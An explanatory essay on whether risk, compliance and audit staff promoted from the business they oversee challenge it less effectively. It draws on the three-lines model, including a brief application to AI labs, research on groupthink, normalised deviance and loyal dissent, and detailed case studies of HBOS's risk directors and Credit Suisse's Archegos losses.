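# Oversight staff promoted from the business they oversee: evidence from banks, internal audit, NASA and AI labs

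## What oversight staff do and why their origin might matter

Oversight staff check the risks that other parts of their organisation take. Banks employ them as risk managers, compliance officers and internal auditors. Engineering agencies employ safety reviewers. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, employ people who judge whether a new model is safe enough to release. The main task in all these jobs is to challenge business decisions, which means questioning their risks and pressing the point until someone answers it or the decision changes.

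Many oversight staff once worked in the business they now check, and some hope to work there next. The worry is that such people object less often than outsiders would and come to accept rule-breaking as normal. The usual defence is that they know where to look for problems, and both claims could be true of the same person.

### The three lines

Large organisations commonly divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". The banking version appears in the draft *Basel Consolidated Guidelines*. The Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors, published the draft in February 2026 and asked for comments by 26 June.

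Suppose a bank's property team wants to make a large loan to a developer. The property team is the first line, which takes the risk and stays responsible for managing it. The risk function is part of the second line. Its staff draw up lending limits for the board to approve, check the loan against those limits, and should object if the loan looks unsound. The compliance function, which watches for breaches of law and policy, is also part of the second line. Internal audit is the third line. Its staff examine whether the lenders and the risk function did their work properly, and report to the board.

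The Basel Committee says risk managers may work closely with a business unit but should take no part in earning revenue, and auditors should not help run the functions they audit. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, has taken a looser view for organisations in general. Under the 2020 edition of *The IIA's Three Lines Model*, one team or even one person could hold both first-line and second-line duties, and second-line roles were "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting arrangements. The IIA replaced that edition on 8 July 2026 with one of its *Statements of Position* (2026). In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the governance commentator Norman Marks complains that the new definition of the second line is broad enough to include finance departments and production supervisors.

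*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey in which 75% of the internal audit professionals who knew the three-lines model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk.

Schuett also described how an AI company could apply it. In a lab preparing to release a new model, the research leads and product managers who build it are the first line. They manage its risks by, for example, training it further on carefully chosen data or restricting who can use it. A risk management team and the legal and compliance team form the second line. An internal audit team forms the third, and might engage a red team, a group that attacks the model to find faults the others have missed. This was mostly a proposal in December 2022, when medium-sized labs, among which Schuett counted OpenAI and DeepMind, usually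 had neither a dedicated risk management team nor an internal audit team. Labs have since made their own arrangements. OpenAI has placed safety teams under research, and Anthropic has made a co-founder the officer for its safety policy.

A lab's technical safety team fits the three lines badly, because it often builds safeguards as well as judging them. In Schuett's scheme, training a model to refuse dangerous requests is first-line work, advising product teams about risks that need specialist knowledge is second-line work, and attacking the finished model to test its safeguards is third-line work. When managers ask a team that does all three whether the model is safe, the team is partly judging its own work. Marks sees the same difficulty with information security departments, which run controls themselves and also challenge other people's.

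Schuett advises AI companies to generally avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety teams, whose members rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. Following this advice is difficult because, as Schuett notes elsewhere in the article, people with expertise in both AI and risk management are probably scarce, so a lab must either teach AI experts to manage risk or teach AI to risk managers from other industries. The AI experts are likely to come from the business, whereas the risk managers are new to it.

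### Origin, next job, reporting line and training

Homegrown oversight staff are people whom an organisation has moved or promoted from the business they now oversee. The label describes only where they came from, but in practice people tend to use it to cover three other facts about a reviewer.

An invented example shows how origin differs from next-job incentive, reporting line and training. A bank promotes its head of property lending to chief credit officer. Her origin is the lending business, and the bank cannot change that. She may plan to retire from the post, or she may hope to run corporate banking in three years, in which case the people whose loans she reviews could help or hurt her prospects. The influence of that hope on her is the next-job incentive. Her reporting line determines who decides her pay, promotion and dismissal, who might be the head of corporate banking or a board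 committee. Her training depends on whether anyone has taught her to review risk, which is a different skill from making loans.

If this officer approves bad loans, observers will probably blame her background, even though a lifelong risk manager with the same boss and ambitions might have approved them too. The remedies also differ, because a board can quickly change a reporting line or pay for training, but can change a reviewer's origin only by appointing someone else.

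The Basel Committee treats reporting lines, training and origin separately. It wants the board or its risk committee to approve the appointment, dismissal and pay of the chief risk officer, the executive who heads the risk function. It wants risk staff to know markets and products, have a command of risk disciplines and receive regular training. It also observes that some banks encourage or require staff to move back and forth between business and risk posts. Reviewers under such a scheme have come from the business and also expect to return to it. If they challenged the business less, it would be unclear from that result alone whether the cause was their background or their expected return.

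### How a business background could weaken challenge

Loyalty is the most familiar explanation. A reviewer who spent ten years on a trading desk knows whose bonus will shrink if she objects. In *Three lines of defence*, Turner (2022) draws on long experience in financial compliance to describe a related case, in which banks move risk staff into the business units to help with controls. Turner writes that this can win the units' support, but relations may become too "pally", and people then miss problems or ignore them. Turner offers no figures, and these staff moved in the opposite direction, from risk into the business. Still, a shared past could produce the same familiarity.

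A reviewer promoted from within the business may also have to judge decisions she made herself, so any fault she finds in them is partly her own. The Basel Committee says risk managers should not oversee activities they once ran, or whose decisions they helped to make or approve. It notes that the same conflict can arise without a change of job. A chief risk officer who votes for a loan as a member of the approval committee may later have to criticise it. Some banks therefore give that officer only a veto, which leaves no approvals to defend. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *Internal Audit* (2023) rules require an auditor appointed from within the bank to wait a year before auditing work for which he or she was responsible.

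Rules of this sort are narrow. A bank could satisfy them by assigning a former property lender to review shipping loans. She would have no past decisions of her own to defend, but she would still hold the lending department's beliefs about which customers are sound and which warning signs are routine.

Shared beliefs of that kind are part of the psychologist Irving Janis's account of groupthink, in which the members of a group put harmony first when they face a problem. Packer (2010), in *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent*, separates two pressures in such accounts. Informational pressure makes members less likely to form a different view, and normative pressure keeps those who have one from voicing it, for fear of ridicule or rejection. Courage helps oversight staff only against normative pressure, because a reviewer who shares the department's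 assumptions has no different view to voice.

This can get worse over time through normalised deviance, the process by which people come to accept breaches because they have caused no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea in a 1996 book about the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, and Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits the book with popularising it. Breaches become acceptable through the reviews themselves. For example, a trading desk with a limit of 100 million dollars might reach 105 million one year. The reviewers look into it, find that no loss has followed, and accept the position. When the desk reaches 112 million the next year, they compare that with the 105 million they have already accepted. After several small increases, each approved, the desk is far above its limit, though nobody ever decided to abandon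 the limit.

On Vaughan's account, there may be no wrongdoing to uncover. Times Higher Education quotes Vaughan's finding that apparent violations had been consistent with NASA's rules, and that over several years the engineers and their managers had come to share a view of the evidence that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". A reviewer who came up through such an organisation would see compliance where a newcomer, reading the limit as written, would see a breach. The newcomer's advantage probably fades, because an outsider who signs the exceptions for five years has taken part in the same process of accepting them. Length of service may therefore matter as much as origin. Vaughan's history makes this process credible, but it describes a whole organisation and does not compare reviewers promoted from within with others.

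### What insiders bring

The case for recruiting insiders starts from the finding that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge what the business does. Schuett attributes this finding to a 2015 critique of the three lines model by Arndorfer and Minto, who also found that these staff sit too close to the profit-seekers and may pick up their attitude to risk. Turner, citing the same work, adds that pay and seniority are considerably higher in the business. Recruiting from the business is an obvious way to get staff with the missing skill, but it makes the excessive closeness worse.

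Former insiders bring knowledge of how the business works, as well as technical skill. Schuett repeats a criticism from earlier research on banks, that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business chooses to show them. Someone who used to prepare reports for risk staff knows what tends to be left out, and can ring an old colleague to ask about it. External auditors are at the other extreme. Schuett points out that they may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive information with them, and that an audit typically covers only one point in time.

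Colleagues may also take insiders more seriously. The Basel Committee says that moving staff between business and risk posts can raise the stature of risk management and improve risk managers' understanding of the business. Outsiders can be taken less seriously. According to Astronomy magazine, the engineers who warned against launching Challenger came from an outside firm and faced stereotypes about outsiders. Experiments with left-leaning and right-leaning Israelis, reported in *Social Identity and Dissent*, suggest one reason. Participants punished a dissenting member of their own group more heavily when the dissent matched the opposing group's position, and those who identified most strongly with their group were especially severe. Traders might react similarly to a colleague who sounds like the regulator, though findings about political groups may not apply to trading floors.

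### Loyalty as a reason to object

Loyalty to the business may also make a homegrown reviewer more willing to object. The psychologist Dominic Packer's *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008) distinguishes dissent, which means challenging a group's norms in order to change them, from disengagement, which means drawing away from the group. People who identify strongly with a group usually conform more than its other members do. But Packer's normative conflict model predicts that they will dissent more when they believe a norm is harming the group, because they care what happens to it. People with weaker ties are more inclined to ignore the problem.

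Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, reported four studies in support. In one, members who identified strongly with their group recalled past disagreements and said they had been motivated by the group's interest. In the experiments, such members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but thinking about how it could harm individuals did not have this effect.

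Attachment to a group is not enough to make people speak up. In one study in Packer's 2010 article on personality, 33 Ohio State University students joined what they believed was an online chat with three fellow students. The experimenter had written the other students' cheerful remarks about campus drinking in advance. About a third of the participants openly disagreed. How strongly they identified with the university made no difference, which Packer expected because nobody had prompted them to think of the drinking as harmful to it. But participants who were high in two personality traits, openness to experience and conscientiousness, were about as likely to object as to keep quiet, while everyone else was much more likely to keep quiet. The sample was tiny and the stakes were low, but the result fits Packer's view that dissent requires both a different opinion and a motive to express it.

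Dahling and Gutworth (2017), in *Loyal rebels*, studied constructive deviance, which is rule-breaking intended to help the organisation. Among employed students, those who identified more with their employer did more of this only if they saw a serious conflict with the organisation's rules. A further study of working adults found the link only among people who felt uncomfortable about the conflict. This supports Packer's model but gives limited comfort about oversight, because risk managers sometimes have to stop employees who break rules for the good of the firm.

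Whether reviewers promoted from the business speak up depends largely on which group they identify with. A former trader who feels loyal to the bank has a reason to object when the desk endangers it, but one who feels loyal to the desk may see no harm to the desk, at least while it is profitable. Under the model, loyal members also have to perceive harm before they dissent, and normalised deviance stops them from perceiving it. They are therefore least likely to dissent where breaches have become routine.

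### Notice, raise, heed

These arguments bear on different stages of the same job. For oversight to stop a flaw, a reviewer has to notice it, then raise it, and then somebody with authority has to heed the objection. The chance of stopping the flaw is the product of the three:

chance stopped = chance noticed × chance raised once noticed × chance heeded once raised

Shared assumptions and normalised deviance make oversight staff less likely to notice a problem. Loyalty and incentives tied to their next job make them less likely to raise it, while credibility with the business makes managers more likely to heed them. The figures below are invented, only to show how these stages combine.

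| Reviewer (invented figures) | Noticed | Raised | Heeded | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Outsider | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Insider, after normalised deviance has set in | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Outsider, after training in the business | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Insider whose pay the board decides | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |

The insider in the top row keeps quiet about half the flaws she notices, while the outsider keeps quiet about only a tenth. She still stops more flaws, 24 in every hundred against the outsider's 16, and loses this advantage only if her chance of raising a flaw she notices falls below about 0.34. Someone who dissents less readily can therefore still be the better overseer. A count of objections would hardly reveal this, because the insider objects to 30 flaws in every hundred and the outsider to 27.

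The lower rows show how much the result depends on factors other than origin. Normalised deviance eliminates the insider's lead even though she is no more timid than before. Training lets the outsider catch up with the insider. The best result comes from an insider whose pay no longer depends on the business, but this optimistically assumes that the change in pay alone makes her as outspoken as the outsider.

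An average can also hide how rarely someone raises the most serious flaws. Suppose that ten flaws in every hundred are grave, and that the insider in the top row raises 55% of the minor flaws she notices but only 5% of the grave ones, because raising a grave flaw would end a former colleague's career. She still raises half the flaws she notices and stops 24 in every hundred, but the outsider would stop nearly seven times as many of the grave ones.

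## HBOS: risk directors drawn from the business

HBOS was a British bank formed in 2001, when the mortgage lender Halifax merged with the Bank of Scotland. It failed in October 2008. The government put public money into it, and Lloyds, a rival bank, took it over. From 2005 HBOS filled its top risk post with executives from other parts of the bank, and two official inquiries later examined the results.

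The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, published its findings on HBOS in April 2013. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to “colossal failure of senior management”* (2013) gives the Commission's estimate that bad loans cost the Corporate Division, which lent to companies, about £25 billion between 2008 and 2011, a fifth of its loans at the end of 2008. The International Division lost £14.5 billion in Australia and Ireland alone, and the Treasury Division, which handled the bank's own funding and investments, lost £7.2 billion. The Commission concluded that these losses would have made HBOS insolvent even if its funding had not dried up.

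Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), carried out the other inquiry. Their report, *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), gives a much fuller account of the risk function, including what the bank told the Financial Services Authority (FSA), its supervisor at the time.

### How HBOS checked its lending

HBOS adopted the three lines but left most of the power with the first. The head of each division decided how much risk the division would take and was responsible for its profits. Risk staff inside a division reported to that head, and their pay was tied to the division's results. The second line was a central department, Group Risk. It had the usual second-line duties and was also meant to add up the risks across the bank, but it had no veto. Jo Dawson, who ran it in 2005, told the Commission that the role "was not an authority, it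 was an influence".

Oversight was weakest on the quality of large loans. In practice the heads of Corporate and International signed off big loans in each other's divisions. Group Risk sampled loans after approval, and tested only whether the lenders had followed the approval process. Internal audit did not judge credit decisions either, because its staff believed Group Risk or the business had the expertise. Each checker could therefore assume that someone else was judging whether the loans were good. The FCA and PRA call this a fundamental gap that let the quality of lending deteriorate "largely unchecked".

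Until November 2007 HBOS had no bank-wide statement of how much risk it would accept. A central credit committee reviewed the Corporate Division's limits for each industry, but when lending reached or passed a limit, the committee typically raised it without much thought about the extra risk. This pattern is consistent with normalised deviance, but the minutes and papers do not show whether committee members had stopped seeing these breaches as breaches or recognised them and gave way.

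The central staff also lacked basic information. In May 2006 the credit committee asked for the bank's total exposure to property, and several parts of the business could not supply a figure. An updated paper in July still had many gaps. By April 2008, 22% of the Corporate Division's credit ratings were out of date. No reviewer, whatever their background, could have challenged the lending very well with such poor data.

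### Three directors in four years

Until the end of 2004 the finance director, Mike Ellis, also oversaw risk. In January 2005 HBOS created the post of group risk director. Its holder ran Group Risk, reported to the chief executive and regularly presented to the board, but did not sit on it.

| Group risk director | In post | Previous work | Next post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jo Dawson | January 2005 to February 2006 | Ran retail sales at Halifax | Chief executive, Insurance and Investment, HBOS |
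| Dan Watkins | March 2006 to September 2007 | Ran Birmingham Midshires, the bank's specialist mortgage arm, then risk director of the Retail Division | Chief executive, Retail Products, HBOS |
| Peter Hickman | 2007 to early 2009 | Director of group finance, HBOS | Chief financial officer, Linklaters, a law firm |

The FCA and PRA state that neither Dawson nor Watkins had earlier risk experience, and that all three directors moved to a new role in the organisation within 18 months. Other records contradict them on two points. HBOS's *Directorate Change* (2007), a stock exchange announcement, lists Watkins as the Retail Division's risk director before his promotion. Powerbase's *Dan Watkins*, a wiki profile based on the bank's website, dates that job from January 2005 and adds a spell in risk management at Birmingham Midshires in the 1990s. So Watkins had at least a year of recent risk work,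 though in mortgages and personal banking, which are very different from corporate property lending. The CFO's *Peter Hickman breaks links with HBOS* (2009), published after the rescue, reports that Hickman left the bank altogether.

Hickman is also only loosely "homegrown". He came from the central finance department, which did not lend or sell, and had spent eight years at the accountants Ernst & Young before joining HBOS in 2004. Dawson and Watkins are the clear cases of people promoted from a business to oversee it.

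Dawson's appointment is the best documented. HBOS had hired a head-hunter to look at outside candidates. In 2004 the FSA required the bank to commission a review of its risk management from the accountants PwC, who found that risk management was generally working well. Once the FSA had accepted that finding, senior managers decided to appoint from inside because it would cost significantly less.

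On 19 January 2005 the manager of the FSA's supervision team rang the chief executive, James Crosby, with two worries about the choice of Dawson. She might not be open with the regulator, and she might have a conflict of interest, since she would be overseeing advisory sales, for which she had just been responsible. Crosby answered that her incentives were right, because her relationship with the FSA would count in judging her success, and she needed to succeed to use the job as "a launch pad for a more senior role".

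Crosby meant this as reassurance, and it has some logic. A reviewer who hopes for promotion will try to please whoever grants it, and if that person rewards a good relationship with the regulator, the reviewer has a reason to maintain one. But the chief executive granted the promotion, and he was also responsible for the bank's growth. About a year later Dawson became head of the Insurance and Investment Division, and she joined the board in May 2006. Watkins went from group risk director straight to a board seat and a retail business. Both moved from a risk post without a board seat to a post with one.

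### The dismissal of Paul Moore

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk, responsible for checking that HBOS complied with the FSA's rules. Unlike Dawson, he came from outside the bank. He was a barrister and had been a partner at the accountants KPMG until 2002. Crosby dismissed him in November 2004, shortly before Dawson's appointment took effect.

Moore set out his side in a memorandum to MPs in February 2009, which *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (van Deventer, 2009) reprinted. He wrote that he had told the board that it should slow down and that Halifax's sales culture had outgrown its controls, but that the company secretary left his remarks out of the minutes. When his department's full report on the sales culture was missing from the audit committee's papers, Moore circulated it himself. The committee's chairman thanked him, but Ellis, his boss, reprimanded him. Ellis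 also reprimanded him for suggesting that someone in his position should report directly to a non-executive director, a board member with no management job in the bank.

HBOS described the dismissal as redundancy. Moore sued under whistleblower protection law, and HBOS settled in mid-2005 for what he called substantial damages, on the condition that he stay silent.

Moore's best-known claim is that the bank then replaced him with a group risk director who had never held a risk job and "had primarily been a sales manager". The bank's account of Dawson's career largely supports this description of her. She had joined Halifax in 2000 to manage retail sales, after working as business development director at Green Flag, a motoring firm, and before that in senior posts in the retail and corporate divisions of another bank, NatWest. "Replaced" is less accurate, because the post was new and senior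 to Moore's. When Ellis briefed the FSA about it in October 2004, the plan was for Moore to stay and for both him and Angela Smith, the head of financial and operational risk, to report to Dawson.

HBOS had intended to put a general manager above two specialists, but it dismissed one of them before the manager started. The original plan makes the manager's appointment look more reasonable and the dismissal more damaging.

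HBOS rejected Moore's version. According to Skinner (2009), a Labour MP suggested to Andy Hornby, Crosby's successor, that the bank had sacked Moore for warnings that proved right and replaced him with someone who had no risk experience. Hornby denied it. In 2012 Crosby gave the Commission his own account of Moore's departure. Herald Scotland reports that Moore replied that his role could not have become redundant, because the regulator required every bank to have someone in it.

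HBOS hired KPMG to investigate the matter. KPMG interviewed 28 people over about 80 hours and reported in April 2005. It found no evidence that Moore had lost his job because he was too effective at it. It concluded that his poor relationships with senior colleagues were a key factor, but credited him with recruiting good people and strengthening his department. It found nothing to suggest that Dawson was unfit for her post.

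KPMG, which carried out the review, was also the bank's external auditor, and Moore was a former KPMG partner. One of the two partners on the review had once worked in the same team as Moore. The FCA and PRA judged KPMG an inappropriate choice even by the standards of 2005, but thought its work appeared comprehensive. Crosby had complained to KPMG that it "interviewed far too many people for far too long". Moore told the regulators that he had not objected to KPMG at the outset, though in his memorandum he complained that it had failed to interview key witnesses.

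The conclusion about relationships is hard to use because a compliance officer will annoy some people whether he challenges them well or clumsily. KPMG relied heavily on the non-executive directors, who were so critical of Moore that KPMG regarded the case against him as "largely incontestable". Yet Moore quotes the audit committee's chairman, himself a non-executive, endorsing "very positive feedback for Paul and the team" in the month of the dismissal. The surviving evidence does not establish why Crosby dismissed him.

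Smith also left, late in 2005. In March of that year she had told the FSA that senior managers gave little importance to better risk management within the businesses, and that Dawson's lack of technical background was a further obstacle. The FSA's staff noted that Smith had been a candidate for Dawson's job and that this might explain her tone. With Ellis retired, the three most senior and qualified people responsible for risk had all gone within about a year.

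Their departure weakened the main argument for appointing a non-specialist. KPMG had reasoned that a group risk director did not need deep technical knowledge if the people below had it. Dawson thought her team was strong, and had recruited a former partner from a large consultancy for technical support. The regulators still thought a loss of expertise and authority was inevitable.

### Two explanations for a weak risk function

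Bright Law's *Case study* reproduces the Commission's finding that the group risk directors were "fatally weakened" because they lacked expertise and experience in running a risk function, because the real power lay with the divisions, and because they knew that "their hopes for career progression lay elsewhere in the bank". The Commission described the weakness of Group Risk as "a matter of design, not accident", and held Crosby, Hornby and the chairman, Lord Stevenson, responsible.

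The FCA and PRA agree with the Commission about the lack of expertise and the divisions' power, but they interpret the quick promotions differently. In their report's section on risk management, they treat the appointments as a sign that the board gave risk a low priority, and they describe the harm as lost knowledge. They argue that a newcomer to risk cannot easily test what senior colleagues say, and that by the time each director had learned enough to do so, the bank was moving them on. The Commission saw a problem of motive, since even a director who understood the loans perfectly would have had a reason to be cautious about challenging the divisions.

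The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem was inexperience, HBOS could have kept Dawson in the job for six years and trained her properly. If it was ambition, a longer stay would have helped only if she had stopped expecting to run a business afterwards.

The evidence for inexperience is somewhat better. A member of the internal audit leadership said in an interview that only the people who worked in one specialised lending unit really understood it, although the unit's managing director disputed this. On ambition, the promotions and Crosby's "launch pad" remark show that the next-job incentive existed, but not that anyone stayed silent because of it. All three directors passed on bad news. Dawson told the FSA in May 2005 that she was concerned about the quality of the divisions' risk staff. In January 2007 Watkins gave the executive committee a paper on the weaknesses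 in how HBOS decided what risks to accept. Hickman warned the board in July 2008 that the bank's management of its loan portfolio was "in its infancy and well behind our peers".

However, these warnings were mostly about systems and staffing, and criticism of systems offends fewer people than objections to a particular loan or a division's growth. Hickman did not always take the cautious side either. In late 2008, working-level risk staff struggled to persuade senior managers, including Hickman, to set aside more money against the Corporate Division's bad loans. He left for a job outside the bank soon afterwards, so hope of promotion within HBOS probably doesn't explain his reluctance.

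Often the failure was that nobody acted on the problems Group Risk had raised. It had identified weak controls in the Australian business but could not get the managers there to fix them. The FSA's staff saw the problem too, and told Dawson in September 2005 that a key test was whether Group Risk could get the divisions to stop doing things.

### How much was due to origin?

Dawson came from the business, could expect to return to it, reported to the chief executive and had no training in risk. Any one of these four facts might have weakened her challenge, and a single bank's case is not enough to separate their effects.

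The Commission traced the bank's insolvency to the Corporate, International and Treasury divisions, and none of the three directors had come from any of them. So neither loyalty to old colleagues nor reluctance to criticise their own past decisions can explain why Group Risk failed to restrain the Corporate Division's property lending.

If anything, a business background seems to have helped where it was relevant. In the passage that Bright Law reproduces, the Commission found that senior managers and central risk staff understood the Retail Division better, that several of them had worked on that side, and that they were more involved in it as a result. Retail was also more willing to accept their involvement. Hickman similarly told the regulators that Group Risk was "a much more effective sort of challenger to Retail than it was to Corporate". To get the same benefit in Corporate, the bank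 would have needed a former corporate lender near the top of Group Risk, but it would then have risked divided loyalty in the division where that mattered most.

Group Risk might, however, have overseen retail lending better whoever was in charge, because retail lending consists of many similar loans with a long record of who repaid, which suits statistical checks. Moore's experience was also the reverse. He told the FSA in December 2004 that he had good relations with every other division and that only Retail resisted challenge. Retail's managers may have listened more readily to former colleagues, but it is equally possible that former Retail managers asked them easier questions about selling, which was Moore's main concern.

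Specialists who had not built their careers in HBOS's business did not obviously do better against the powerful divisions. Smith described having difficulty challenging the heads of the Corporate and Business Banking divisions. Group Risk was already struggling before anyone from sales ran it. In January 2004, a year before Dawson took over, an FSA director told Crosby that the bank's controls "were not adequate and behind the industry".

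The three directors also differed more than the phrase "successive non-specialists" suggests. Watkins had done some risk work, and the chairman of the audit committee called him the best head of risk he had seen at HBOS. Hickman came from finance. Under all three, the director reported to the chief executive, the department had no veto, the divisions set their own appetite for risk, and the Corporate Division went on lending. That favours the reporting line and the balance of power as explanations, but the evidence is modest because it comes from only three people in one bank, during a boom that hid most of the damage until 2008.

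### Evidence from many companies

Studies of larger samples also provide more evidence that a risk officer's standing and reporting line matter than that the officer's origin does. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of 72 large American banking groups. A group scored higher if, for example, it had a chief risk officer, that officer was among its five best-paid executives, or the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. Groups with high scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, performed better and were less exposed to rare, very large losses. HBOS would presumably have scored poorly, since its risk director was not on the board and soon left. But a cautious board may both pay its risk officer well and avoid bad loans, in which case the officer's standing is partly a result of the board's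 caution.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared banks by whom their chief risk officer reported to. Banks whose officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and returns on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Again, the reporting line may not be the cause, because a board that asks to hear from its risk officer directly is probably attentive in other ways too.

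The study that comes closest to separating the effect of shared history from that of power over appointments covers fraud at companies in general. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that fraud was more likely, and its detection less likely, where the chief executive had appointed more of the top executives and directors. Connections through a past employer, education or a social organisation had no significant effect. Crosby chose Dawson, and according to Moore did so against the initial wishes of other directors. These results suggest that a board should worry more about the chief executive making such an appointment than about any past the two shared. But the study measured executives' ties to their chief, not a reviewer's ties to the department under review, and fraud is much narrower than reckless lending.

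None of the three studies recorded whether the risk officer came from a business unit or from outside. To measure the effect of that background, a study would need to compare the two kinds of officer at banks where risk officers have the same reporting line and usually move on to the same job.

### The rules that followed

City AM's *HBOS risk boss says lessons of failure have not been learned* reports that Moore told the Commission that risk and compliance officers should report to non-executive directors, because executives are responsible for growth and may not act on concerns that get in its way. He added that the non-executives he had seen on risk committees were generally inadequate and lacked technical expertise. At HBOS, for example, only one of the six people who sat on the audit committee between 2005 and 2008 had helped run a bank, and he arrived in 2007.

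The Basel Committee adopted much the same idea in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). The board or its risk committee should approve the chief risk officer's appointment and dismissal, a provision the 2026 draft keeps. If the officer loses the post, the bank should announce it publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The officer should also be able to meet the board or its risk committee without executives present.

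Britain introduced the Senior Managers Regime in March 2016 to make individuals answerable. The FCA and PRA regard HBOS as ample justification for it. A bank's chief risk officer needs the regulators' approval before starting the job. Under the PRA's rules, the head of risk also has direct access to the board in its supervisory role, and the bank cannot remove that person without the board's prior consent. A senior non-executive, normally the chair of the risk committee, is personally responsible for protecting the risk function's independence.

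Some of these rules would have changed little at HBOS. The FSA already had to approve Dawson and did so in 2005, which the FCA and PRA consider justifiable given what the supervisors knew. Moore was not the chief risk officer, so a rule protecting only that post would not have covered him. A rule requiring the board's consent to his removal might not have saved him either, given what the non-executives told KPMG. The requirement to explain a removal to the supervisor could have made more difference, because it would have forced Crosby to give the FSA his reasons at the time.

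The rules also address dismissal much more directly than promotion. A bank may still appoint a sales manager to run risk if the regulators approve, and reward her eighteen months later with the job of running a division. To prevent the later promotion, the bank would need a cooling-off period between overseeing a business and joining it.

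## Credit Suisse and Archegos: a salesman put in charge of risk

Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when one client, Archegos Capital Management, could not pay what it owed. Archegos was a family office, a private firm that invested the fortune of former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang. Thirteen months earlier, the bank had promoted the salesman who looked after Archegos to run the risk unit within the business that was supposed to keep Archegos within its limits. HBOS had made a similar appointment, but the Credit Suisse records are detailed enough to show who agreed to each decision.

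Most of those records come from Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management*, which a special committee of four directors published in July 2021. The committee's lawyers and advisers held more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other data. The directors were reviewing their own bank, and they found no evidence that anyone had warned the board, a finding that was in their interest. But they strongly criticized senior managers, and the British regulator later relied on much of their account.

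### Swaps, margin and the two risk teams

Archegos bet on shares largely through swaps with the bank. Suppose a client wants to profit from $25,000 of a company's shares but has only $5,000. It gives the $5,000 to the bank as security, called initial margin, which here is 20% of the position. The bank pays the client for any rise in the shares' value. The client pays the bank for any fall, and also pays interest whether the shares rise or fall. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so its gains and losses on them cancel out what it pays or receives. It is at risk only if the shares fall and the client can't pay. It then has to sell the shares at the lower price, with only the margin to cover the loss.

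Credit Suisse used "static" initial margin for Archegos's swaps, a dollar amount typically fixed for two years. If the shares in the example rise to $30,000, the same $5,000 covers only 16.7% of the position. "Dynamic" margin rises with the position and can include surcharges for risks such as holding too much of one share. The bank and client also settle gains and losses daily, as variation margin. A client whose shares have risen can leave its gains with the bank as an extra cushion, but it can withdraw them at any time.

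Two teams watched these risks. Prime Services, the business that served hedge funds, had its own risk unit, placed close to the traders and clients. The unit set margins and checked that clients stayed within their limits. Its head reported to the head of Prime Services. The credit risk department, part of the second line, set the clients' limits. It could also veto any credit risk it considered unacceptable, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023).

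### The appointment

In February 2020 the head of Credit Suisse's in-business risk unit died in an accident. The two co-heads of Prime Services and the bank's head of equities chose as the replacement a managing director who had spent 13 years in sales and marketing on the swaps desk. He had been at the bank for 20 years but had never worked in risk, and the bank's special committee found that he had no training in leading a risk unit. He had to learn mainly from people junior to him, because he was the only managing director in the unit's American team.

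In the Bloomberg report *Credit Suisse's risk chief was also the chief sales person*, Natarajan and Halftermeyer (2021) wrote that nobody had accused the risk chief of impropriety in his earlier trades with Archegos. They noted that moves from sales to risk are not typical, though some banks make them. They also reported that his sales role ended when he changed jobs and that another member of the unit monitored Archegos day to day. Yet the special committee found that he became the unit's main contact with Archegos, so he kept the relationship after changing departments.

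The unit he took over was already short of experienced people. It lost three directors between 2017 and 2020, and the bank either did not replace them or replaced them with much less experienced staff. The analyst assigned to Archegos told the committee that he had covered 15 to 20 clients in his previous job in client services and about 100 after joining the risk unit.

### How both lines came to discount the breaches

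Archegos's swaps had mostly been bets on falling prices, which offset the shares it held in an ordinary account at the bank. In early 2020 Archegos began to reverse these bets. By May the swaps were adding to its bets on rising prices, and Archegos was breaching both limits the bank relied on most.

One limit applied to "potential exposure", an estimate of the most the bank could lose if the client defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. The limit for Archegos was $20 million. The estimate passed $200 million in April and reached about $530 million in late August. The other limit applied to the loss that would remain after margin in a stress test where shares fell by 30% in developed markets and 45% in Japan and emerging markets. On 22 July that loss was $828 million, against a limit of $250 million.

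Staff in both lines distrusted the potential exposure figures. The bank had changed its model in January 2020, and many results had jumped, some because of faulty data. Staff therefore usually investigated a high number, which took a long time, or disregarded it. The bank confirmed in February 2021 that the figures for Archegos were valid, and the Prudential Regulation Authority considers the doubts unwarranted. The special committee was more sympathetic to them, because the model put Archegos's potential exposure near zero three weeks before the default. The model was unreliable, and its worst error was this underestimate, which made the client look safe.

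Breaches were also common throughout the bank. In October 2020 internal auditors counted 1,004 open breaches of credit limits in the investment bank's trading business. Market movements had caused 824 of them, and these were on average 100 days old. Archegos had met every margin call, even in the market turmoil of March 2020, and staff in both lines repeatedly cited this as a comfort. The breaches were frequent and, so far, harmless, which are good conditions for normalised deviance. Staff still recognised them as breaches and discussed them often. But according to Credit Suisse's special committee, they concentrated on making each breach go away and did not ask what the breaches implied about the client.

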